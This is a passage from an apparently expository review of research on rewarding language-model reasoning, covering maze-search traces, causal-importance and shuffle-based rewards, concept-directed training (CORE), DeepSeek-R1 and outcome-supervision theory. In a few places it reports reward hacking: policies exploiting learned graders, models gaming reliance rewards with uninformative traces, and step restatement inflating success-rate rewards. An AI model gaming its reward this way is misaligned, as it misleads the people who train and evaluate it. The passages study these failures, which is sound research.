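|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
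| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 |

Accuracy rose for all four models, but the random-wall model trained on correct traces wrote far more invalid traces than before. The share of all mazes that it solved with a valid trace fell from 45.6 percent (0.562 × 0.811) to 38.7 percent (0.891 × 0.434), so the extra mazes it solved with invalid traces only partly explain the change.

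The most common new error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, which rose from 18 to 40 percent of traces across the five tests. A model makes this error if it skips the line that creates a cell, so some of the invalid traces may be searches with lines left out.

### The case that answer rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers does make correct reasoning more common. Suppose a fraction p of a model's traces are correct. A correct trace leads to the right answer with probability α, and a faulty one with a lower probability β. With a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantages are

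correct traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

faulty traces: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, correct traces average +1.00 and faulty ones −0.43. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes correct traces steadily more likely, as long as α is greater than β. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when a model has learned bad habits that happen to give right answers.

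The random-wall model meets the assumption but is still a counterexample. Before GRPO, about 40 percent of its traces across the five tests were valid, and nearly all of those led to a solution. After an invalid trace, it solved the maze only about 10 percent of the time. Yet GRPO reduced the share of valid traces to 33 percent. The formulas average over all invalid traces, but invalid traces that reach the right answer get the same positive advantage as valid traces that do. If these invalid traces are easier for the model to write, their share can grow faster.

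The argument fits large pretrained models better. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with rewards for correct answers, using CoT-Pass@K. This metric is the chance that at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and a correct reasoning trace. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each trace several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

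When only answers counted, the original model caught up with the trained one given enough attempts. When traces counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the original model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no gain on one with many physics problems.

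These results depend on the judge. Reinforcement learning changes how a model writes as well as how it reasons, and a judge may be more likely to approve a tidy, complete trace. The all-or-nothing maze checker doesn't have this problem, but it would reject an abbreviated trace that a mathematician might accept.

### Rewarding efficient proofs

Valmeekam and colleagues could have used their checker as a reward, but they used it only for measurement. The closest study to the experiment they didn't run is *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training*, by Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to prove statements from simple rules in English. For example, the rules are that anyone nice is furry, anyone nice and furry is cold, and anyone cold is quiet. Given that Gary is nice, the model has to prove that he is quiet, which takes three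 steps. If there is also a rule that Gary is smart if he is nice, "Gary is smart" is a valid but useless step.

The models first imitated searches made by A* or by a similar algorithm that doesn't estimate the distance to the goal. GRPO then used one of four rewards. The simplest gave 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. The others also gave 0 for an incorrect proof but reduced the reward for inefficient ones:

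reward = 2^(1 − cost / reference cost)

A proof with twice the reference cost therefore receives a reward of 0.5. One version measured cost by counting steps, so adding "Gary is smart" to the three-step proof would lower the reward to about 0.79. The other two used the totals that A* assigns to the statements a proof relies on, one with an exact estimate of the remaining distance and the other with a rough estimate.

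On ProofWriter, a dataset of short proofs, the best 3-billion-parameter model improved from near zero to 93.5 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that saw ten worked examples in its prompt, scored 79.6 percent. All four rewards improved on imitation alone, and the plain correctness reward gave the highest accuracy. The A* rewards mainly made the proofs more efficient. On a second dataset with longer searches, none of the rewards made the larger model more accurate than imitation had.

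Opedal and colleagues call the A* signals process rewards, but a proof with one wrong necessary step earns no reward for its correct steps. The study therefore shows that small models can learn to write fully valid reasoning when the reward requires it, but not that credit for individual steps helps. It also can't repeat the swapped-trace result, because the proof is the answer, so a proof about somebody other than Gary would score 0.

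### Rewarding traces that affect the answer

Another approach is to reward a model for relying on its trace, without checking whether the trace is valid. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures this reliance by cutting a trace off at different points and seeing how much the probability of the model's answer changes. The paper calls this measure causal importance of reasoning (CIR). CIR is zero if the answer is just as likely before the trace begins.

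Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answer rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle lowered CIR on 19 of them. Models trained to answer without a trace did about as well as models that wrote one, or slightly better, on puzzles where the trace had ended up with little influence and little usable information. On the other puzzles, models that wrote a trace scored 18 percentage points higher.

Two changes made answers depend more on the traces. On eight puzzles where they had barely done so, imitating 64 traces from a stronger model before training with answer rewards raised final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and also raised accuracy. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR, without lowering accuracy.

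Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found serious side effects when they tried CIR and similar measures as rewards. Their explanation is that a model can make its answer sensitive to cuts by writing a trace with little useful information and then guessing. They propose changing only the order of the steps:

score = log-probability of the answer after the original trace − average log-probability after shuffled traces

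A frozen copy of the original model computes the probabilities. Only correct answers receive this extra reward. The correct answer with the highest score in its group gains 0.3 and the one with the lowest loses 0.3, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five unseen kinds. The comparison included two older measures: "early answering", which also cuts the trace short, and "adding mistakes", which inserts errors. A further reward, sufficiency, measures whether another model gives the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and question together. The last column comes from a separate test with misleading hints. Among cases where the hint changed the model's answer from right to wrong, it gives the share of traces that mention the hint.

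| Reward | Unseen puzzles solved (%) | Average trace length (tokens) | Hints acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.0 | 1,331 | 20.2 |
| Answers only | 41.8 | 1,890 | 18.8 |
| Answers and early answering | 34.2 | 350 | 4.8 |
| Answers and CIR | 34.2 | 316 | 10.7 |
| Answers and adding mistakes | 43.0 | 754 | 16.1 |
| Answers and sufficiency | 43.8 | – | 13.3 |
| Answers and order (CRoS) | 46.8 | 1,762 | 34.0 |

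Compared with answer rewards, the two rewards based on cutting made traces more than 80 percent shorter. Fewer than a third of those traces explicitly derived their answer, compared with 74 percent under CRoS. Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes made models less likely to catch them. The share of traces with self-correction fell from 18 to 12 percent, and on one number puzzle, the share of steps that tried a calculation fell from 80 to 31 percent.

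CRoS also made the model more likely to follow misleading hints than answer rewards alone did (a rate of 0.218 compared with 0.139), and less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Its lead in accuracy is also less secure than the table suggests. On a test with five times as many problems, the CRoS model solved 44.9 percent and the answer-only model solved 43.6 percent.

The CRoS researchers also report better reasoning, using Wen and colleagues' measure and the same judge. With one attempt, the share of problems with both a right answer and a correct trace was 15.3 percent before training, 18.8 percent after answer rewards and 19.4 percent after CRoS. Dividing these figures by the share of problems with right answers gives the proportion of right answers that had a correct trace, which barely changed, staying between 42 and 43 percent. Both rewards therefore produced more correct reasoning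 because they produced more right answers.

There is no reason to expect a reward for reliance to do so. A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s relies completely on that step for its answer, but the step is wrong.

### What would reconcile the findings

Pretraining may be part of the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. The percentages solved look quite different from those of the small models:

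| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five tests. On depth-first mazes the lead was 23 points, and every solution came with a valid trace. The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones because swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model, but training on answers alone also greatly improved on it. This model was also about twenty times larger than the others, and its traces were in English, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Pretraining a small model on English and repeating the experiment would help separate these differences.

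However, the content of a trace can matter even for a small model with no pretraining. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap with 124-million-parameter models and artificial word problems like those behind the graph-matching reward. The training problems had up to 15 operations. Models trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 20 percent of those with 15. On problems with 20 to 23 operations, they scored 16 to 17 percent, about what a model would get by always answering 0, while models trained on correct traces scored 58 to 83 percent.

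The difference between mazes and word problems may come from how much a network can work out without writing it down. It can solve a short word problem this way, but a long one needs intermediate results, which a trace about another problem doesn't contain. The small models could evidently find many maze paths without a relevant trace. This explanation also fits the finding that, after training with answer rewards, traces have little influence on a model's answers to puzzles it can learn to solve without them.

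Even where content matters, an invalid trace can help. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled 10 percent of the text in the training traces, accuracy on the longest problems was 60.1 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for clean traces, although none of the resulting traces passed the checker. With 30 percent shuffled, accuracy fell to 27.8 percent. A lightly scrambled trace still contains most of the numbers a model needs for its next step.

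The choice of measure also explains some of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues count all problems solved with sound working, and that count can rise with accuracy even if the share of right answers with sound working stays the same. In the maze experiment, both measures rose after GRPO for the Wilson model and fell for the random-wall model, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict.

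None of these studies compared rewarding valid search steps with rewarding solutions alone. The maze checker makes that experiment practical. Two copies of the random-wall model could train on the same mazes, one with each reward, and then attempt caves and loopless mazes. If the copy rewarded for valid steps kept producing valid traces but solved no more of the unfamiliar mazes than the other copy, the reward would have preserved the procedure without improving transfer.

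## Rewarding the use of concepts instead of steps

A policy can write correct steps and still pick the wrong concept for a problem. *CORE* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried to train a policy directly to choose and use the right concept. The policy practises on questions about mathematical concepts, and in two of the three methods it gets help from the text of a concept when all its attempts fail.

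### Reciting a theorem and applying it

The concepts came from a Chinese algebra textbook, which Gao and colleagues translated into English so that models were less likely to have seen the text. The textbook supplied 236 short texts on concepts and 140 multiple-choice exercises. They asked GPT-4o to describe the concepts behind exercises it had failed because of conceptual errors, and most of its descriptions were correct.

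The paper's main example is the Rational Root Theorem. If a polynomial with integer coefficients has a root p/q in lowest terms, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. For example, 2x² − 7x + 3 has the root 1/2, where 1 divides 3 and 2 divides 2. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly. But when an exercise wrote the root as q/p, so that p had to divide the leading coefficient, the model still applied the usual version and gave the wrong answer.

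Mancoridis and colleagues call this gap between defining a concept and applying it "potemkin understanding." The example doesn't show how common the gap is, because the researchers questioned GPT-4o only about exercises it had failed. GPT-4o may also simply have misread the letters, which people do too.

To measure the problem on a larger scale, Gao and colleagues had a language model write multiple-choice quizzes on each concept, and 1,110 remained after GPT-4o checked them. The researchers asked models each question four times, once in its original form and three times with the answer options reordered. Under a stricter test, a question counted as correct only if the model got all four versions right. Qwen2-Math-7B scored 74.33 percent on the original questions but 45.92 percent on the stricter test. Gao and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models rely on shallow heuristics.

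### What shuffled options measure

A fall of this size can occur even if the model isn't using a shallow heuristic. Suppose a model gets a question right with probability p each time, whatever the order of the options, and its errors are independent. It then gets all four versions right with probability p⁴. The last column of the table shows this value, assuming every question is equally hard.

| Model | Original order (%) | All four right (%) | Expected from independent errors (%) |
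|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 74.3 | 45.9 | 30.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.8 | 36.3 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 20.3 | 4.0 |

All three models did better than this, as expected, because some questions are easier than others. Differences in difficulty could explain the whole result. If Qwen2-Math-7B always got 39 percent of the questions right and had a 58 percent chance of getting each of the others right, regardless of the order of the options, it would get 74.4 percent of the original questions right and all four versions right for 45.9 percent of them.

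Scores based on a majority vote over repeated attempts are more informative, since voting removes much of the randomness. With voting, Qwen2-Math-7B fell only from 87 to 76 percent, so most of its original drop was probably noise. The other two models still fell by 24 to 26 points, so the order of the options probably affects some of their answers, although a close vote can also change by chance. Asking each question four times in the same order would have shown how much of the drop was due to shuffling.

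Even if shuffling caused the whole drop, the drop would show a failure of consistency, not of transfer, because only the letters attached to the options change. A model that had memorised the right answers word for word would pass. So would one that had learned a rule like Benny's, on any question where the rule happened to work. The test can detect a preference for option C, but it doesn't measure whether a model could use the concept in a new kind of problem.

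### Three ways of training on concepts

CORE-Base, the simplest of the three methods, is GRPO with an outcome reward on the quizzes. The policy generates four solutions to each question and is never given the text of the concept.

The second method, CORE-CR, applies when all four solutions are wrong and ordinary GRPO gives the policy nothing to learn from. VeriGate uses a PRM in this case, while CORE-CR puts the text of the concept before the question and has the policy try again. These new attempts replace one or more of the failed ones and earn a bonus of 0.4, and GRPO then updates the policy as usual.

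As published, the formula adds the bonus to every replacement attempt, right or wrong. If there is one replacement and its answer is right, the four rewards are 1.4, 0, 0 and 0, and the replacement's advantage is +1.73. If its answer is wrong, the rewards are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, but its advantage is still +1.73 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The policy would therefore learn equally strongly from either answer. With two replacements, one right and one wrong, the advantages are +1.66 and −0.09, so the right answer counts for more.

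CORE-KL also acts only when all four attempts fail. The policy writes a solution with the concept text in front of it. Software then goes through this solution token by token and compares two sets of probabilities for the next token, one with the concept text and one without:

divergence = sum over tokens of P(with concept) × log [P(with concept) / P(without concept)]

Suppose the solution has reached "A is orthogonal if A′A equals the", where A′ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. With the definition, the policy gives "identity" a probability of 0.8 and some other word 0.2. Without it, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is then 0.53, and it would be 0 if the two predictions agreed. Training adds up the divergences, multiplies the total by a weight and uses the result as a penalty, which pulls the policy's predictions without the concept towards its predictions with it.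 The weight is 0.03 if the guided solution is right and 0.005 if it is wrong.

CORE-KL therefore gives the policy a signal at every token, as a step-level reward does at every step. But this signal favours whatever the policy would write after reading the text, which can include false steps.

### Gains inside and outside the textbook

Gao and colleagues tested the policies without giving them any concept texts. For each question they took the most common answer among 21 attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2-Math-7B. The second column is a count, and the others are percentages. The average covers ten benchmarks from outside the textbook, including the three on the right.

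| Training | Textbook exercises right (of 140) | Outside average | MATH | TheoremQA | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 64.6 | 69.1 | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| Imitation | 63 | 62.2 | 59.4 | 44.2 | 19.7 |
| CORE-Base | 71 | 66.7 | 71.1 | 40.4 | 33.9 |
| CORE-CR | 73 | 67.2 | 71.4 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| CORE-KL | 78 | 67.0 | 70.5 | 44.2 | 32.9 |

All three methods improved on the untrained model, but most of the improvement outside the textbook came from training on quizzes with an outcome reward. Adding the concept text raised the average score outside the textbook by at most half a point. Compared with CORE-Base, CORE-KL solved seven more textbook exercises and CORE-CR solved two more. Each method was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

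TheoremQA requires models to apply named theorems, so it should be the best outside test of concepts. CORE-KL gained 9.6 points on it, but so did plain imitation, which made the model worse at most other tasks. The gain may also come from very few questions. TheoremQA has 800 questions, but all five scores in the table match 18, 21, 22 or 23 correct answers out of 52. If the researchers used only 52 questions, the 9.6-point gain is five more correct answers.

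Three other models, trained only with CORE-CR, gained less. Their averages rose by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 points, and each model got worse on at least one benchmark, by up to 2.9 points.

It is also unclear why training on linear algebra should help with many of these benchmarks. One of CORE-CR's larger gains, 3.4 points, was on school word problems that come with a table of numbers and don't require linear algebra. Reinforcement learning on almost any suitable mathematics questions might have produced this gain, for example by making the model more careful or more likely to finish its answer properly.

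### What the comparisons isolate

Random rewards and extra attempts don't explain CORE's gains. Gao and colleagues tested both with controls on the same data. In one, GRPO used random rewards. In the other, the policy generated six solutions and trained on the four with the highest rewards. Neither control changed the average on seven benchmarks by more than 0.1 points, while CORE-Base raised it by 1.9 and CORE-CR by 2.1.

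The paper's conclusion that GRPO alone doesn't produce the effect goes too far, because CORE-Base is ordinary GRPO on the quizzes and produced most of the effect. The second control may have failed for a different reason. If four of the six solutions are right, training on the best four leaves no wrong one to compare them with, so every advantage is zero. The paper also lacks a control that uses GRPO on the same number of routine exercises, which would show whether it matters that the quizzes are about concepts.

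Another experiment tested whether the policy was just absorbing knowledge from the much larger model that wrote the quizzes. The researchers had Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a model the same size as the policy, write the quizzes instead, and kept the 670 that it could also solve. Training with CORE-CR on these still raised the average on eight benchmarks by about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the original quizzes, so a stronger teacher evidently isn't essential.

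No version of CORE rewarded individual steps for being correct. The closest was a variant of CORE-Base in which a second copy of Qwen2-Math-7B read each solution and added 0.4 to its reward if it named the target concept and used it correctly, regardless of its final answer. The paper calls this process supervision, but each solution received a single bonus, not a reward for each step. The variant averaged 78.7 percent on seven benchmarks, slightly below CORE-Base without the bonus (79.1) and CORE-CR (79.5). This result provides little evidence about step-level rewards, especially because the researchers believed the model used as the grader was poor at applying concepts.

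A bonus for naming a concept could also put good solutions at a disadvantage. A pupil who adds the boxes of eggs before multiplying by 12 uses the distributive law without mentioning it. A competent grader who rewards each correct step would give that solution full credit, but the bonus would favour one that mentions the law.

To check whether the policies used concepts more, Gao and colleagues read solutions to 19 textbook exercises that CORE-CR and CORE-KL had both solved but the untrained model or CORE-Base had not. In 10 of the 19, both solutions used the target concept correctly with no sign of guessing or other shortcuts. The other nine were mixed. Gao and colleagues say this rules out shortcuts as the main source of the gains, but they did not read the untrained model's successful solutions in the same way, and those might have looked similar. The selection also leaves out exercises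 that the untrained model solved but CORE-CR, CORE-KL or both got wrong. The paper's counts imply that there were 13 of these.

A test with distractions provides better evidence. The researchers put one to three irrelevant concepts in front of each exercise and counted how many correct answers each model kept. CORE-CR and CORE-KL kept more than the untrained model or CORE-Base, even on the 48 exercises that all four had solved. In training, the concept in front of a question had always been the right one, so a policy that had merely learned to follow whatever text came first should have done worse on this test. However, only these two policies had been trained with text in front of the question, so they may have just been more used to the format.

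### Asking pupils to explain

Teachers can direct attention to a concept with less effort by asking pupils to explain. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson did this in their experiments on the equal sign. After each practice problem, pupils saw a right and a wrong answer, supposedly from children at another school, and had to say how each child had got the answer and why it was right or wrong. The researchers analysed only the "why" replies, because the "how" replies mostly described a method.

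In the first experiment, all the children had these prompts. Those who had learned the concept referred to making the two sides equal in 54 percent of their explanations, compared with 15 percent for those who had learned a procedure. During practice, 42 percent of the concept group used more than one correct method, compared with 10 percent of the procedure group. Children who gave more conceptual explanations went on to do better on practised problems, transfer problems and questions about the concept, even after the researchers controlled for the type of lesson and earlier knowledge.

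The second experiment tested whether explaining causes learning. All 48 children had the concept lesson. Half then solved six problems with prompts to explain, and the other half solved twelve without them, which took about the same time. The groups did not differ reliably on practised problems, on transfer (F(1, 43) = 0.23) or on conceptual knowledge (F(1, 43) = 0.63). With only about 24 children per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the prompts. The extra problems were also useful, because the share of children in the group without prompts who had used grouping at least once rose from 32 percent after six problems to 60 percent after twelve.

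Prompts may matter more when nobody has taught the concept. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson cite an earlier experiment in which prompts improved transfer, but not conceptual knowledge, for pupils who had learned a procedure. They also point out that most studies that found a benefit from prompts gave more time to the pupils who explained.

CORE's bonus for naming a concept is somewhat like these prompts. Pupils who mention the principle tend to know more, but getting them to talk about it didn't measurably help once they had learned it. Naming the right theorem in a solution may likewise indicate conceptual knowledge without producing it.

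### Comparing two correct methods

Another approach is to show pupils two ways of solving the same equation. For 3(x + 2) = 15, the method in most textbooks is to multiply out first, which gives 3x + 6 = 15, then 3x = 9 and x = 3. Dividing both sides by 3 first is shorter, because it gives x + 2 = 5. Pupils need some grasp of what can be done to an equation to see why both methods are allowed.

Rittle-Johnson and Star tested this in 2007 with 70 seventh graders, in a study described in *Developing Flexibility in Math Problem Solving* (Wong, 2008). Pupils worked in pairs on 12 equations, each solved in two ways. Some pairs saw the two solutions side by side and answered questions comparing them, while others studied the same solutions one page at a time. The pupils who compared solutions improved more at solving equations, including unfamiliar ones, and used the shortcuts more often. Both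 groups improved equally in conceptual knowledge. Comparison therefore produced something like Star's deep procedural knowledge.

The benefit of comparing methods depends on what pupils already know. *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) reviews a later study of 236 pupils. Those who had not yet tried algebra learned less from comparing methods than from studying them separately. When the researchers covered less material in more time, comparison no longer put beginners at a disadvantage. In a year-long trial, teachers used the comparison materials much less than planned, and their classes learned no more than other classes.

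GRPO also compares solutions, but only by their rewards, so an outcome reward gives the policy no information about how two correct solutions differ. Step-level rewards don't provide this information either if every step in both solutions is valid. Neither kind of reward gives the policy the comparison that helped pupils, which was between two correct methods.

The tests from this research would also suit models. In one item from Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2020), a pupil goes from 5(x + 3) + 6 = 5(x + 3) + 2x directly to 6 = 2x, and the test-taker judges whether this is a good way to start. In another, the test-taker decides, without solving either equation, whether 98 = 21x and 98 + 2(x + 1) = 21x + 2(x + 1) have the same solution. A model could solve both equations anyway, so the experimenter would have to check its reasoning trace or limit how much it can write.

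### Explaining a worked step by its structure

*Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures* (Lee, MacLellan and Weitekamp, September 2026) describes a program that works out how one line of a solution turned into the next by searching through possible calculations. The program shows what explaining a step to oneself might involve, though it isn't a language model and has no reward.

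For example, a textbook gives the derivative of 4x⁶ as 24x⁵. The program, which has no rule for derivatives, represents both expressions as trees and matches the parts that play the same role, so 4 corresponds to 24 and 6 to 5. To work out how each number changed, it starts from the original number and first tries calculations that use nearby numbers and operations. It finds 4 × 6 = 24 and 6 − 1 = 5, which together give the general rule that axᵇ becomes abxᵇ⁻¹.

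The order of the search matters because many calculations give the right number by coincidence. For example, the derivative of 2x² is 4x, and the 4 could come from 2 × 2, 2 + 2 or 2². Lee and colleagues tested the program on 120 changed numbers from 70 worked steps. The first calculation it found that gave the right number was the intended one in 104 cases, compared with 32 for a search in random order. It needed 94 percent fewer calculations than the random search to reach all the intended ones. Most of this reduction came from trying nearby numbers first. A simpler version that ignored the position of operations did equally well with about a third of the calculations.

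To test transfer, the researchers used 16 kinds of worked step, each with one example and two new problems. The program's first choice of rule solved 28 of the 32 new problems. When it could use the first new problem to choose among the rules it had already found, it solved the second in all 16 cases. One more example was enough to eliminate the rules that had fit the original example by coincidence, much as a problem that needs borrowing exposes a wrong rule for subtraction.

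The program had a lot of help. In the new problems, the researchers told it which number had which role, so it didn't have to recognise where the rule applied. The new problems also had the same structure as the example, so this was a test of near transfer. Every change needed only one arithmetic operation, and the intended calculation was always among those the program could try. Lee and colleagues present the program as a hypothesis about how people learn, but have not yet compared it with human learners.

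The program also addresses only the "how" question that Matthews and Rittle-Johnson set aside. It can discover that the exponent moves to the front and falls by one, but it has no representation of what a derivative is or why the rule holds. In the terms used for pupils, it acquires procedural knowledge very efficiently.

### Do models gain what pupils gained?

There is little evidence so far that concept-directed training helps models the way the concept lesson helped the pupils in Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's study. Those pupils did no better than the procedure group on the form of problem they had practised, but much better when the problems changed. The policies trained with help from concept texts show nearly the reverse. Their lead over CORE-Base was largest on the textbook exercises, which are closest to their training problems, and almost disappeared on outside benchmarks.

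The tests may partly explain this. Most of the outside benchmarks don't require the textbook's concepts, so a policy could understand those concepts much better without scoring higher. A fairer test would stay within linear algebra but change the form of the problems, for instance by asking for a proof or a counterexample instead of a multiple-choice answer.

Another difference is that the lesson on the equal sign was new to many of the pupils, while GPT-4o could already state the Rational Root Theorem when it got the exercise wrong. If models' main problem is failing to use concepts they can already recite, showing them the text again may help less than practice on problems where the usual version of a theorem gives the wrong answer.

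## Training on answers or whole proofs instead of steps

Some developers reward correct answers or whole proofs instead of individual steps, and expect sound reasoning to develop because it helps the model succeed.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 didn't use a process reward model

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a version called R1-Zero with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems. It earned one reward for a correct answer, as checked by rule-based software, and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

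The researchers had also tried PRMs, and they give three reasons for dropping them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because labels from models may not be good enough and people can't label enough steps. Third, they write that the policy inevitably exploits a learned grader that supplies the reward, and that retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates the process. They found PRMs useful for choosing among finished solutions and for guiding searches, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

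The worry about exploitation also applies to learned graders of whole solutions, and Guo and colleagues avoided those too for reasoning problems. When they later used learned graders to make the finished model more helpful in general conversation, they did so only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer training led to reward hacking. Their main choice was therefore between learned graders and exact checks, so their argument is weaker against a step reward that software can compute exactly.

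They give no accuracy figures for the PRM attempts, and they write that these failures don't show that the approach can't work. The answer reward also produced no meaningful improvement on AIME in early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and worked only with larger ones.

The finished DeepSeek-R1 solved 75 percent of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training. It can't have memorised those answers, but the problems are of a familiar kind, so the result is evidence of near transfer. Neither the reward nor the test checked whether the model's reasoning traces were valid.

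### How much data outcome rewards need

An outcome reward gives one number for a whole solution. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from an outcome reward doesn't require far more data than learning from a reward for every step.

They assume that every step has a true reward and that a solution's total reward is the sum. With step supervision, a learner sees each step's reward in a set of recorded solutions. With outcome supervision, it sees only the totals. The learner can then look for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, and use these estimates as if somebody had labelled the steps. The theorem limits how wrong the estimates can make the predicted reward of a new policy. Leaving out a constant factor,

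error ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps in a solution, n is the number of recorded solutions, |R| is the number of possible reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour.

An overrated step and an underrated one can cancel out in the total. This does no harm if they cancel on every route through a problem, because the totals are still right. Otherwise, the totals for the routes where they don't cancel reveal the errors, provided the data include those routes often enough.

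The coverage condition compares how often the new policy and the recorded data reach each situation and take each action there. C is the largest ratio of the new policy's frequency to the data's. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, the recorded solutions chose at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect the situation at later steps, each of the new policy's choices appears in half of the recorded solutions, so C is 2. Its complete sequence of choices appears in only about one in a million (2²⁰), so the ratio for whole sequences is about a million. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision depended on the ratio for whole sequences. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for single steps is enough, as it is for step supervision. Outcome supervision may still need more data, but only by a factor that grows as a power of H, not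 exponentially.

This result is less useful for language models than it sounds, because the situation at each point is all the text so far, which includes every earlier choice. In the example, C for the last step would therefore also be about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a related training method. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but both guarantees require enormous amounts of data. The theorem also covers only data collected in advance, whereas in GRPO the policy writes new solutions throughout training.

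Even where the theorem applies, it concerns how much data is needed to earn a given reward, not understanding. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, a policy that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6s earns the full reward, and more data won't change that. If the reward is meant to measure whether the steps are valid, an answer check gives that solution the wrong total reward, so the theorem's assumption fails. The theorem doesn't cover far transfer either, because C is infinite when a new problem calls for steps that never occur in the data.

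Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step with the model's success rate after it, estimated by sampling, can favour a policy that is worse than the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. Suppose a model succeeds half the time from the start of a problem, 80 percent of the time after a good first step, and always after a second. The two steps earn 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. If the model restates its first step before going on, it earns another 0.8.

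They also prove that rewarding the change in the success rate avoids this problem. Here the changes are 0.3 and 0.2, and restating a step adds nothing. The changes sum to the final result minus the starting success rate, so the best policy is the same as under an answer-only reward. Such a step reward might speed up learning, but it can't make an invalid route to the right answer earn less than a valid one.

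### Learning to find errors from verdicts alone

Outcome rewards can also train a grader instead of a policy. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a model a problem and a solution it had not written. The model wrote out its thoughts, labelled each step of the solution right or wrong, and then judged the final answer. Its reward was 1 if that judgment was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it had written about the steps. Training used 3,200 solutions to MATH problems.

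The models became much better at finding the first wrong step. They were tested on ProcessBench, whose score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. One version of Qwen3-4B rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and another, which reasons at length, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The second version scored higher than every other trained PRM in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters (78.3).

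The skill also carried over to harder problems. The score of the model that reasons at length rose by 17.6 points on MATH problems and by 24.0 and 20.6 on two sets of olympiad problems. Some of the gain may have come from learning how to report errors it could already detect. Before training, this model scored only 52.1 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, surprisingly low for a model that could solve most AIME problems.

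Fan and colleagues checked whether the models had simply become better at mathematics. The table compares their method with ordinary training on correct answers. The first two columns of figures show percentage accuracy on recent competitions, and the last shows the ProcessBench score.

| Model and training | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | Finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
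| Rewarded for solving problems | 55.8 | 33.3 | 62.8 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 53.3 | 31.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 80.8 | 54.6 | 85.2 |

Training the model to solve problems didn't improve its ability to find errors, and training it to give verdicts didn't clearly improve its ability to solve problems. A model trained only on answers may therefore remain poor at judging reasoning, even if it solves more problems.

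The gains were smaller for agents, models that carry out tasks such as searching the web or using software. Accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose by 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points for three models. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or explored without finding anything, so there may be no clearly wrong step for the grader to identify.

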